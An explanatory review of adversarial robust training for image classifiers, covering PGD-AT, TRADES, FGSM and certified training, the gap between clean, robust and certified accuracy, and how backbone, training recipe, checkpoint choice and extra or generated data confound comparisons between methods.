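# Fair comparison of robust training methods: controlling the backbone, the data, the training budget and the evaluation

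## How robust training works and how its results are scored

Robust training methods train a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs, within stated limits, to fool it. Researchers have developed most of these methods on image classifiers, which are neural networks that assign each picture one label from a fixed list. A paper that proposes a new method normally supports it with a table in which the new method scores higher than older ones. The table is good evidence for the method only if nothing else could have produced the difference, but in this field many other factors can.

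### Adversarial examples and the threat model

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the weakness to the nearly linear behaviour of neural networks. If a model multiplies each of *n* input values by a weight and adds up the results, an attacker can raise each value by a small amount ε where the weight is positive and lower it by ε where the weight is negative. If the weights have average size *m*, the total shifts by ε*mn*. This shift grows with the number of values, even though each value moves by only ε, and even a small picture has thousands of values. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, changes of up to a quarter of the brightness range gave a simple classifier an error rate of 99.9%.

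A threat model specifies which changes the attacker may make and what the attacker knows. The most common test case is CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the network receives 3,072 numbers, each stored on a scale from 0 to 255. The attacker may change each number by at most 8, which papers write as ε = 8/255, about 3% of the range. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, describe such limits as small enough that the true label should stay the same, and they assume an attacker who knows the network completely. They add that robustness to small pixel changes is necessary but not sufficient. A network that resists changes of 8/255 may still misclassify a rotated or recoloured photograph.

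### Training against an attacker

Ordinary training looks for network weights θ that make the average loss *L* small, where the loss is a number that grows as the prediction moves away from the correct label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

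Here *x* is an image, *y* its label, δ the alteration and 𝒮 the set of alterations that the threat model permits. The attacker looks for the permitted alteration that gives the highest loss (the inner maximum), and the trainer chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss as low as possible (the outer minimum). Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, and much of the difference between robust training methods is in how they approximate it.

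PGD-AT, the usual baseline, approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes several small steps. With the settings Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, one training step runs as follows.

1. Draw a batch of training images and add to every colour value a random change between −8 and 8.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives for each colour value the direction that raises the loss. Move each value by 2 in that direction.
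3. Wherever the total change now exceeds 8 in either direction, set it back to the limit. This is the projection.
4. Repeat the move and the projection until there have been seven of each.
5. Compute the gradient of the loss on the altered images with respect to the weights, and update the weights.

Each attack step replaces δ with clip(δ + α · sign ∇<sub>δ</sub>*L*(θ, *x*+δ, *y*), −ε, ε), with step size α = 2/255. Each weight update takes eight gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training.

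This procedure relies on two assumptions, both supported mainly by experiments. The first is that the attack comes close to the worst case. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. The second assumption is that the gradient at the altered image is a good direction for improving the weights. Danskin's theorem guarantees this for smooth functions and exact maxima. Neither condition holds here, so the evidence for this assumption is that the loss kept falling during training.

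TRADES, the second standard baseline, comes from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They began by splitting the errors a classifier makes under attack into two parts: images it gets wrong anyway, and images it gets right but which lie so close to a decision boundary that a permitted change can push them across. Their loss has one term for each part:

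$$L\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big) \;+\; \beta\,\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L\big(f_\theta(x),\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

The left-hand term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The right-hand term grows with the difference between the network's prediction on the unaltered image, f<sub>θ</sub>(*x*), and its prediction on the altered one. The correct label plays no part in it, so the attack inside TRADES differs from the one inside PGD-AT: it searches for the change that moves the prediction furthest, right or wrong. (It has to start from a little random noise, because at the unaltered image itself the gradient is zero.)

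The weight β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, sets the balance between the two terms and strongly affects the results. They trained ResNet-18, a residual network with 18 layers, on CIFAR-10 at a range of β values. At β = 0.1, the network correctly classified 91.31% of unaltered test images and 26.53% of images under a 20-step PGD attack. The figures were 87.01% and 44.68% at β = 1, and 81.72% and 50.64% at β = 5. TRADES is in effect a family of procedures, one for each β, so a TRADES score reported without β is hard to interpret.

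The approximation that needs the least computation is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It changes every colour value by the full ε in a single step, in the direction that raises the loss, and training on the result takes only two gradient computations per update. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) showed that this training can protect against stronger attacks, though researchers had for years regarded it as useless against them. The protection depends on the starting point and step size used in training. When each attack began at the unaltered image, the trained network scored 85.18% on unaltered images and 0.00% under a 50-step PGD attack. Starting at a random point within the limit raised the score under PGD to 44.01%, and lengthening the step from 8/255 to 10/255 raised it to 46.06%. With a step of 16/255, it fell back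 to 0.00%.

Wong and colleagues named this collapse, in which the network learns to withstand only the one-step attack, catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) found that the random start fails to prevent it at larger limits. The paper attributes the benefit of the random start to shorter alterations, for which a one-step linear approximation is more accurate.

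Wong and colleagues also concluded that FGSM training with a random start is as effective as PGD-AT. That is true when compared with the 45.80% that Mądry and colleagues had published for PGD-AT, but that figure came from a different network and a weaker attack. When Wong and colleagues ran PGD-AT themselves, with the same accelerated schedule as FGSM, it reached 50.69%. FGSM training took 12 minutes instead of 69, but scored more than four points lower.

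Certified training aims to produce networks whose robustness can be proved. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, replace each colour value with the interval of values the attacker could give it, and compute for every layer an interval that must contain each possible output. A layer with weights *W* and offsets *b* turns an interval with centre μ and radius *r* into one with centre *W*μ + *b* and radius |*W*|*r*. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), in *CTBENCH*, give the example *y* = 2 − ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The sum lies in [−2, 2], its ReLU in [0, 2] and *y* in [0, 2], so *y* can never be negative. The training loss combines the ordinary loss with the loss computed from the lowest score the intervals allow for the correct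 class and the highest they allow for every other class.

### Clean, robust and certified accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Researchers also want to know robust accuracy, the share that it classifies correctly under every alteration in the threat model. Croce and colleagues point out that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so researchers can only compute bounds on it for networks of useful size.

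Papers report robust accuracy as the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under a named attack, often AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. A successful attack proves that the network can fail on that image, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the network is robust there, since a better attack might have worked. The reported figure is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues measured a single CIFAR-10 network at 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. Even a long PGD attack can miss an alteration that fools the network. Gowal and colleagues show a handwritten eight that the network still classified correctly after 200 PGD steps from each of ten starting points, although exhaustive search found an alteration that it classified as a two.

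Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a verifier, a program that computes guaranteed limits on a network's outputs, proves that no permitted alteration changes the correct answer. A verifier can fail on a safe image because its intervals are too wide or its time runs out, so certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound. The two bounds are close for one CIFAR-10 network that Gowal and colleagues trained with interval bounds at 8/255. Interval bounds alone certify 31.56% of the test images, a slower and more exact solver certifies 32.04%, and the network still classifies 34.77% correctly under a PGD attack. Its true robust accuracy is therefore between 32.04% and 34.77%. Its clean accuracy was 49.49%.

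The ranking of methods can depend on which measure a table uses. Mao and colleagues trained the same small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with PGD-AT and with MTL-IBP, a method that blends the PGD loss with the interval loss. At 8/255 their robust accuracies were almost equal, at 35.93% for PGD-AT and 36.02% for MTL-IBP. PGD-AT had higher clean accuracy, 78.71% against 54.28%. MTL-IBP had a certified accuracy of 35.41%, while PGD-AT's was roughly zero because the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images in 1,000 seconds each. The PGD-AT network is hard to verify, and its true robustness could lie anywhere up to 35.93%.

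### What a comparison of methods has to isolate

The same method can score very differently in different studies. Like Mao and colleagues, Pang, Yang and colleagues (*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, 2020) and Pan and Yao (*FastAT Benchmark*, 2026) trained networks with PGD-AT on CIFAR-10. All three groups used a limit of 8/255, tested with AutoAttack and used no extra training images.

| Source | Network trained with PGD-AT | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
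|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues | CNN7, a small convolutional network | 78.71% | 35.93% |
| Pan and Yao | ResNet-18 | 85.35% | 44.33% |
| Pang and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 82.52% | 48.51% |
| Pan and Yao | ResNet-18, with weight averaging | 82.36% | 50.49% |
| Pang and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10, a much larger network | 86.07% | 52.19% |

The results differ by more than 16 points, although the method is nominally the same. Part of the difference comes from the backbone (the network's architecture and size). But the two plain ResNet-18 rows differ by four points, although both runs used the same batch size, initial learning rate and weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small). Averaging the weights over the course of training adds six points to Pan and Yao's baseline. An author who compared a new method on the larger network with the lowest of these baselines could report a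 large gain even if the method improved nothing.

Such settings make up the training recipe: the optimiser, learning-rate schedule, weight decay, batch size, image augmentation and anything else outside the method itself. Pang and colleagues tabulated the recipes behind 21 published methods and found runs of 30 to 300 epochs (passes through the training data), batches of 32 to 256 images and three different values of weight decay. In their own experiments, a slightly different weight decay could lower robust accuracy by more than seven points. Recipes still differ. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) uses 100 epochs and a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), which also compares against PGD-AT and TRADES, uses 200 epochs and a weight decay 25 times smaller.

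A reported score thus depends on the method, the backbone, the training data, the recipe, the tuning effort, the compute, the attack and the seed, which fixes a run's random choices. A comparison of methods has to isolate the method's effect from those of the other seven factors.

### Three different questions

"Better" can mean at least three things in a results table: one finished model beats another, one method beats another when both use the same training recipe, or one method beats another when researchers tune each within the same budget.

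Someone choosing a classifier to deploy cares how well the finished model performs, regardless of whether its advantage came from the method or from a larger backbone, so a leaderboard such as RobustBench gives a usable answer. Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, distinguish evaluating a finished model from evaluating the method that produced it. Fresh test images are enough to estimate a model's expected error on new data. A method's error is the average of such expected errors over all the training sets and seeds it might have been given. Luo and Barber proved that no test that only runs the method and examines the results can be reliably informative about this average unless the available data amount to many times the size of one training set. The same limit applies to comparing two methods. On CIFAR-10, everyone trains on the same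 50,000 images, so repeating a run with new seeds measures how a method varies on those images but not how it would perform on another sample.

*Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions* (2018) examines the common practice of training many models per approach, choosing the best model from each on development data and comparing the two on the test set. A higher test score for the model from approach A does not show that approach A is better.

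Pan and Yao's benchmark compares more than twenty methods under a shared recipe, with one backbone per dataset, one schedule and no outside data. It repeats each run with three seeds. How the methods compare depends on that recipe and on what counts as part of the recipe rather than the method. For example, LIET, a single-step method, reaches 49.99% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, which is more than five points above PGD-AT without weight averaging but slightly below PGD-AT with it.

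A shared recipe can also suit one method and severely weaken another, so another approach is to tune each method separately, with the same amount of search for each. Mao and colleagues did this for certified training. Almost every method then beat its published results, and the claimed advantage of the recent ones shrank. Researchers disagree over whether shared settings or separate tuning is fairer, and the two can lead to opposite conclusions. For example, a recipe that fixed the training attack's step size at 16/255 would leave Wong and colleagues' FGSM training with a robust accuracy of 0.00%. With a step size of 10/255, it comes within five points of PGD-AT in less than a fifth of the time.

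## Holding the backbone fixed

Papers usually identify a backbone by a short name such as ResNet-18, which gives the architecture (the kind, number and width of the layers). The name leaves out the activation function, the settings of the normalisation layers, the processing of the image before the first layer, the starting weights, and anything added to the network after training. Most of these can change the scores by as much as a new training method does, so a fair comparison holds all of them fixed.

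### What the backbone includes

Pang and colleagues trained six architectures on CIFAR-10 with PGD-AT and otherwise identical settings. They trained each one twice, with batch normalisation in train mode during the training attack in one run and in eval mode in the other. Batch normalisation layers rescale the values inside a network by their mean and variance. In train mode they compute the mean and variance from the current batch of images, and in eval mode they use running averages from earlier batches.

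| Architecture | Clean accuracy, train mode | Clean accuracy, eval mode | AutoAttack, train mode | AutoAttack, eval mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPN26 | 83.67% | 84.56% | 48.50% | 48.30% |
| ResNet-18 | 82.52% | 83.48% | 48.51% | 48.75% |
| SENet-18 | 82.20% | 84.11% | 48.72% | 48.95% |
| GoogleNet | 83.97% | 85.26% | 48.73% | 48.83% |
| DenseNet-121 | 85.38% | 86.33% | 51.58% | 51.24% |
| WRN-34-10 | 86.07% | 87.38% | 52.19% | 51.93% |

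Changing only the architecture can shift robust accuracy by up to 3.7 points, and parameter count is a poor predictor of it. DenseNet-121 has less than two-thirds as many parameters as ResNet-18 but scores three points higher. It also comes within about 0.6 points of WRN-34-10, which has almost seven times as many parameters as DenseNet-121. WRN-34-10 is a WideResNet with 34 layers, ten times as wide as the basic design. Doubling its width, to WRN-34-20, raised the AutoAttack score in train mode to 53.26%.

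The batch-normalisation mode hardly affects robust accuracy, but eval mode raises clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points. Mądry and colleagues used train mode, while the original TRADES code uses eval mode. Running PGD-AT and TRADES from their original code therefore gives TRADES a small advantage in clean accuracy that is unrelated to its loss. Pang and colleagues recommend eval mode because in train mode the running averages include every intermediate step of the attack.

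The activation function is the operation each unit applies to its weighted sum. Most robust networks use ReLU. On ResNet-18, replacing it with Softplus, a smooth curve of similar shape, raised accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack from 53.58% to 54.30%, while GELU lowered it to 52.21% and Tanh to 49.12%. The Tanh score also reflects a cut in weight decay to a tenth, which Pang and colleagues needed to train that network properly. Softplus helped less on larger networks, lowering PGD accuracy by 0.16 points on WRN-34-10 and raising it by 0.27 on WRN-34-20. If a paper introduces a new loss and a smooth activation together on ResNet-18, part of its gain could come from the activation and might disappear on a wider network.

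Preprocessing matters because it can change the size of the attack. Many pipelines subtract a mean from each colour value and divide by a standard deviation. If the divisor is 0.25, an attacker who may change the divided values by 8/255 can change the original image by only 2/255, and the network looks more robust than it is. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a study of pretrained networks, uses the standard remedy of making this step part of the network, so that the limit applies to the original image. Input resolution must also match, because a larger image gives the attacker more values to change.

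Some defences add a component to a trained network. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the RobustBench leaderboard and found such additions in two leading CIFAR-10 entries at 8/255. The most robust entry, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, is a WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse, an operator that simplifies the network's internal features. The entry with the highest clean accuracy, MixedNUTS, combines a robust classifier with a non-robust one. Neither result is evidence about a training method unless the same component is also added to the networks trained by the competing methods.

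Other components take part in training. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, inserts a module after the fourth block of ResNet-18 and after the third block of WRN-34-10. The paper tests the module under PGD-AT, TRADES and MART, which treats misclassified images differently from correctly classified ones. It also compares the module with seven other plug-in defences, which is fairer than comparing it only with the plain network, because the plain network lacks the extra computation.

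### The clean accuracy that robust training costs

The backbone also has to match when measuring how much robust training reduces clean accuracy. Papers on robust training normally compare their clean accuracy with that of earlier robust models, but not with that of an ordinary network. Bunzel made this second comparison for all 186 robust models in four RobustBench rankings, subtracting the clean accuracy of a non-robust reference from that of each robust model.

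The shortfall depends on the reference, so Bunzel used eight. Six came from public leaderboards for ordinary image classification: the best score, the median, and the median of the top ten, each with and without models trained on extra data. The seventh was the best score up to the year the robust model appeared. The eighth was the published accuracy of an ordinary network with the same architecture. The table gives the average shortfall in percentage points against four of these references, counting exact architecture matches separately.

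| Ranking | Robust models | Best standard model | Median standard model | Matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each value within 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, total change (Euclidean length) within 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, each value within 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 (10 models) |
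| ImageNet, each value within 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 (30 models) |

In the largest ranking, the average gap in clean accuracy between robust and standard models shrinks by more than a third, from 12.0 to 7.6 points, when each robust model is compared with a standard model of the same architecture. This is mainly because the best standard model on CIFAR-10 scores 99.50%, while the networks that robustness researchers use reach about 95% to 96% with ordinary training. A small part of the drop occurs because two of the 98 models have no architecture match and are left out of the 7.6-point average. One of them has a clean accuracy of only 44.73%, which adds about 0.4 points to the 12.0-point average. Matching by year makes almost no difference (11.9 points), because the record for ordinary training has stood at 99.50% since 2020.

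The main weakness is the matching of robust models to non-robust references. Bunzel found a reference for 184 of the 186 models, but 94 of these are proxies, meaning related architectures with published scores. For example, the reference for WideResNet-70-16 is WideResNet-40-8, which is shallower and half as wide, and has an accuracy of 95.34%. If the larger network would score higher with ordinary training, the proxy understates the accuracy lost to robust training. One robust WideResNet-70-16 scores 0.17 points above the proxy, whereas every robust model with an exact match in the same ranking scores at least 0.84 points below its reference.

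Dropping the proxies does not fully solve the problem, because it also changes which robust models enter the average. On CIFAR-100 only ten of 38 remain, so the fall from 17.5 to 14.0 points may be due more to the change of models than to the proxies. The exact matches are also imperfect, because the reference scores come from different projects with their own recipes, and about a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 used extra training data. The matched comparison controls only the architecture, although Bunzel describes it as isolating the effect of adversarial training. Isolating that effect would require training each network with and without adversarial training, using the same data and an otherwise identical recipe. Bunzel lists a step in that direction, standardised evaluation of both kinds of model, as future work.

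### When the ranking depends on the backbone

When every method uses the same backbone, the backbone cannot explain the differences between them. Those differences may still change on another backbone. Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one factor, here the method, depends on another, here the backbone.

Two recent papers each trained up to about a dozen methods on both ResNet-18 and the much larger WRN-32-10. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) proposes training separate copies of a network for separate goals and periodically merging their weights. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) proposes PIAT, which blends the weights after each epoch with those from earlier epochs. The table shows some of their AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

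| Source | Method | ResNet-18 | WRN-32-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | PGD-AT | 44.37% | 46.11% |
| Wang and colleagues | TRADES, β = 1 | 40.32% | 49.81% |
| Wang and colleagues | RMC, trained against several types of attack | 48.32% | 50.00% |
| Wang and colleagues | Generalist-D, merging two attack-trained copies | 46.24% | 53.29% |
| *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training* | PGD-AT | 46.33% | 47.78% |
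| *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training* | TRADES, β = 6 | 48.04% | 50.38% |
| *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training* | RAT | 45.20% | 51.56% |
| *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training* | PIAT with an added loss term | 48.80% | 53.83% |

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, TRADES trails PGD-AT by four points on the small network and leads by almost four on the large one. Their own method also does worse than RMC on ResNet-18 but better on WRN-32-10. They report a standard deviation below half a point, so chance is unlikely to explain reversals of this size. On CIFAR-100, however, TRADES trails PGD-AT on both networks, and by more on the large one (21.63% against 25.64%).

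The evidence for RAT is weaker. It rises from seventh of eight methods on ResNet-18 to third on WRN-32-10, passing PGD-AT, while PIAT leads on both networks. The ResNet-18 figures in the table come from the best checkpoint (the saved version of the network that did best under PGD during training). At the final checkpoint, RAT already leads PGD-AT on ResNet-18, 44.30% to 41.36%. The paper gives only one figure per method for WRN-32-10 and doesn't name the checkpoint, so the reversal may come from checkpoint choice.

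Both papers changed the training recipe along with the backbone. They trained ResNet-18 with five times the weight decay and a tenth of the initial learning rate used for WRN-32-10. The PIAT experiments also trained ResNet-18 for 120 epochs and WRN-32-10 for 180. The reversals therefore can't be attributed to the backbone alone.

Some of these interactions have a plausible mechanism. In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) split robustness much as TRADES does, into classifying the unaltered image correctly and keeping the same prediction under every permitted change. They call the share of images whose prediction stays the same, right or wrong, perturbation stability. When they trained 34-layer WideResNets of different widths with TRADES on CIFAR-10, wider networks had higher clean accuracy but steadily lower stability, and a network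 five times the basic width was slightly more robust than one ten times the basic width.

Their explanation uses the slope of the loss. For an attacker who may change each value by at most ε,

$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\big[L(\theta,x+\delta,y)-L(\theta,x,y)\big]\;\le\;\varepsilon\,\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\big\lVert\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\big\rVert_1$$

The left side is the damage the attacker can do. The right side is ε times the steepest slope within the attacker's reach, where the slope is the sum of the absolute gradients over all colour values. Wu and colleagues use theory for very wide networks to argue that this slope tends to grow with width unless training penalises it more strongly. In TRADES, β sets the strength of that penalty. They conclude that a β tuned on a small network is too low for a wide one, although researchers commonly reuse it to save time.

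Pang and colleagues' results fit this account. With the same recipe and eval mode, TRADES led PGD-AT under AutoAttack by 1.9 points on WRN-34-10 and by 1.3 on WRN-34-20. Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results fit it less well, because TRADES gained far more from the larger network than PGD-AT did, even with β as low as 1. Width and penalty strength can explain some interactions, but they can't be used to predict which method will perform better.

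Some gains do carry over from one backbone to another. *S2O* (2026), which adds a training term computed from statistics of the network's weights, reports improvements of 1.39 points on PreAct ResNet-18 and 1.45 on a WideResNet under a 20-step PGD attack. The two improvements are not strictly comparable, because the baseline was plain TRADES on the smaller network and TRADES with adversarial weight perturbation, a further defence, on the larger one.

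A result on one backbone therefore supports a claim about that backbone only. To support a broader claim, researchers need to run every method on at least one small and one large network and retune settings such as β on each. They also need to report the results separately, because an average could hide a reversal in how the methods rank.

### Pretrained backbones

The broadest test of interaction concerns fine-tuning, in which training starts from a network already trained on a large image collection. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* fine-tuned 40 pretrained backbones, from 5 to 90 million parameters, with each of two methods: TRADES at β = 1, and PGD-AT with an attack that sets its own step size. It used six small datasets, with roughly 1,000 to 7,000 training images each, and gave every combination the same computing time for tuning. It then measured accuracy on unaltered images, under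 three types of attack, and under common corruptions such as blur and snow.

The study ranked all 80 combinations of backbone and method on each of 30 tests (six datasets under five conditions) and scored each combination by how many others it beat. After 50 epochs of training all the weights, TRADES scored higher than PGD-AT on 17 of the 19 large backbones, 11 of the 14 medium ones and 3 of the 7 small ones (counting every ViT-Base as large, as the study's list does). The trend with size is weaker if accuracies are added up instead, with TRADES winning on five of the seven small backbones. On either measure, a study using only EfficientNet-B0 would rank the two methods in the opposite order from one using only ConvNeXt-Base.

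The starting weights matter even when the architecture is the same. With TRADES, ConvNeXt-Base, a large convolutional network, averaged 66.0% over the 30 tests when it started from supervised training on ImageNet-22k, a dataset with about 22,000 classes, and 48.8% when it started from training on image–caption pairs followed by ImageNet. With PGD-AT and the ImageNet-22k weights, it averaged 53.3%. TRADES therefore beats PGD-AT by almost 13 points when both use the ImageNet-22k weights, but loses by more than four when only TRADES switches to the weaker ones. Some of these differences may come from imperfect tuning, since the time limit allows few trials for a large network.

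Which starting weights do best depends on how the network is fine-tuned. Weights from adversarial training took the top three places when fine-tuning lasted only five epochs, and again when it changed only the final layer, but the best of them came ninth after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning. The combination that came first after 50 epochs, ConvNeXt-Base with ImageNet-22k weights and TRADES, was 57th of 80 after five. The pretraining method may also interact with the fine-tuning method. All the robust starting weights came from versions of PGD-AT, and among the networks that used them, fine-tuning with TRADES gave the best result on five of the six datasets, though the average difference between the two methods was not statistically significant.

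Two methods need to start from the same weight file to be compared fairly, and "an ImageNet-pretrained ConvNeXt" could describe several files. If the weights were pretrained on different images, the methods also differ in their training data.

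## Holding the data fixed: training sets, synthetic images and validation splits

Researchers start from a benchmark's original training set, vary its images by augmentation, and sometimes add real photographs from elsewhere or synthetic ones from a generative model. They set some images aside for validation during development and score the finished network on the test set. Extra images alone can raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about nine points, and the choice of which checkpoint to report can change it by eight, while most differences between methods are smaller.

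### Original images and augmentation

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The usual augmentation pads each training image by four pixels, randomly crops it back to its original size and randomly flips it left to right. Pan and Yao apply this augmentation to every method in their benchmark. Stronger augmentations include Cutout, which blanks out a patch; mixup, which blends two images and their labels; and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another.

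Stronger kinds of data augmentation have helped robust training less than ordinary training. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, suggest that augmented images stay too close to the originals. They made 10,000 mixup images and searched for the nearest neighbour of each among training images, test images and the other mixup images. They measured distance between the features a trained network computes from each image, rather than between pixels. The nearest neighbour was a training image in 90.34% of cases and a test image in 3.91%.

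The value of an augmentation also depends on the other training data. IDBH, a scheme designed for adversarial training, does better than its rivals when a network is trained only on the original images. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) tested it on a WideResNet that was also trained on a million generated images. IDBH reached 63.24% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 63.35% for plain cropping and flipping, and none of the five alternatives tested beat the plain version. A gain from augmentation on the 50,000 original images may therefore disappear once the training set grows.

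### Extra real images

For years, the main source of additional CIFAR-10 data was 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. Researchers selected images from it and labelled them with an ordinary classifier. Gowal and colleagues cite one WRN-70-16 design that scored 57.14% without these images and 65.87% with them. This 8.7-point gain is more than four times the lead TRADES had over PGD-AT when both used WRN-34-10 and the same training recipe. The collection is no longer available because it contained offensive images.

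Large web collections can also contain copies of test images. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) collects estimates of the overlap with standard test sets: under 1% for a collection from Instagram, 1% to 5% for LAION-400M, and up to 21.5% for the captioned images used to train the CLIP model. The estimates come from different detection methods, so they are not directly comparable. Model developers made most of them and often concluded that the overlap had little effect on their results.

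Measuring that effect is tricky because removing duplicates also makes the training set smaller. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026), which studies classifiers of malware rendered as images, separates the two effects. One comparison takes a single trained model and compares its accuracy on test images that have a near-duplicate in the training set with its accuracy on the rest. Another fixes the test set, removes all its near-duplicates from the training pool, and then trains either on distinct images only or on random images together with their duplicates. Accuracy depended on the number of distinct images, and adding duplicates of training images did not restore the lost accuracy, so the original advantage had come from copies of test images. The same design would work for robust accuracy.

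### Generated images and the "no external data" label

Gowal and colleagues replaced the extra photographs with synthetic ones. They trained a generative model and an ordinary classifier on the original training images, drew new images from the generator, and labelled them with the classifier. They then trained a robust network on a mixture of both kinds:

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{original}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,x+\delta,\hat y(x))\Big]$$

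Here ŷ(*x*) is the classifier's label for a generated image and α is the weight on the original images. In practice they used the TRADES loss in place of *L*. The table gives their results for WRN-28-10 with a million images from each of five generators. The FID, or Fréchet inception distance, measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. The two neighbour columns give the results of repeating the nearest-neighbour test described above.

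| Generator | FID | Nearest neighbour is a training image | Nearest neighbour is a test image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 54.44% |
| Gaussian fitted to each class | 117.62 | 0.13% | 0.22% | 55.37% |
| VDVAE | 26.44 | 11.97% | 12.14% | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 14.97% | 14.81% | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 28.13% | 27.22% | 58.17% |
| DDPM, a diffusion model | 3.15 | 29.29% | 29.17% | 60.73% |

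Even the Gaussian samples, which are coloured blurs, added almost a point. Images from the diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image in many small steps, added more than six points. A WRN-70-16 trained for 2,000 epochs with 100 million of these diffusion images reached 66.10%, slightly more than the same architecture had reached with extra real photographs.

Wang and colleagues then kept almost the same training pipeline but replaced the generator with EDM, a newer diffusion model. With the same architecture, batch size and number of epochs, robust accuracy rose 4.6 points to 70.69%, even though they used half as many generated images. Both groups trained with TRADES, so most of the gain probably came from the images.

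Synthetic data has remained central since these results from 2021 and 2023. Wang and colleagues' network still ranks first for CIFAR-100 on RobustBench, with 42.67% under AutoAttack. On ImageNet, Gowal and colleagues had gained less than a point from generated images, but Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) reached 71.54% in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* by scaling up both the synthetic data and the model. Adding more images eventually stops helping. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) cite work in which CIFAR-10 robustness levels off near 90%. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses the generator differently, by training the classifier to align its internal features with those of the diffusion model. Such a method can draw on the generator's training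 data without adding any generated images.

RobustBench marks the CIFAR-100 leader as using no extra data, although a note beside the entry lists 50 million synthetic images. The mark is defensible because the image generator was trained only on the original CIFAR-100 training images, but another network with the same mark may have trained on the 50,000 originals alone. On CIFAR-10, the robust accuracy of WRN-70-16 networks trained without external data ranges from 57.14% to 70.69%, depending largely on the generated images and the longer training they make worthwhile.

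The label becomes still harder to interpret when the generator was trained on images from outside the dataset. Tiny ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet with 200 classes. Without generated images, WRN-28-10 scored 21.56% on it. Adding a million images from a generator trained only on Tiny ImageNet raised the score to 23.40%, while a million from a generator trained on all of ImageNet raised it to 31.30%. Most of the larger gain depended on outside photographs, which influenced the classifier through the generator. Wang and colleagues disclose this difference, but users of commercial or web-scale generators may be unable to do the same. *Not All Similarity Is Leakage* (2026), a study of synthetic faces, points out that developers often do not disclose what data these generators were trained on. Anyone checking for leakage first needs to find out whether the generator was trained on the dataset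 being used.

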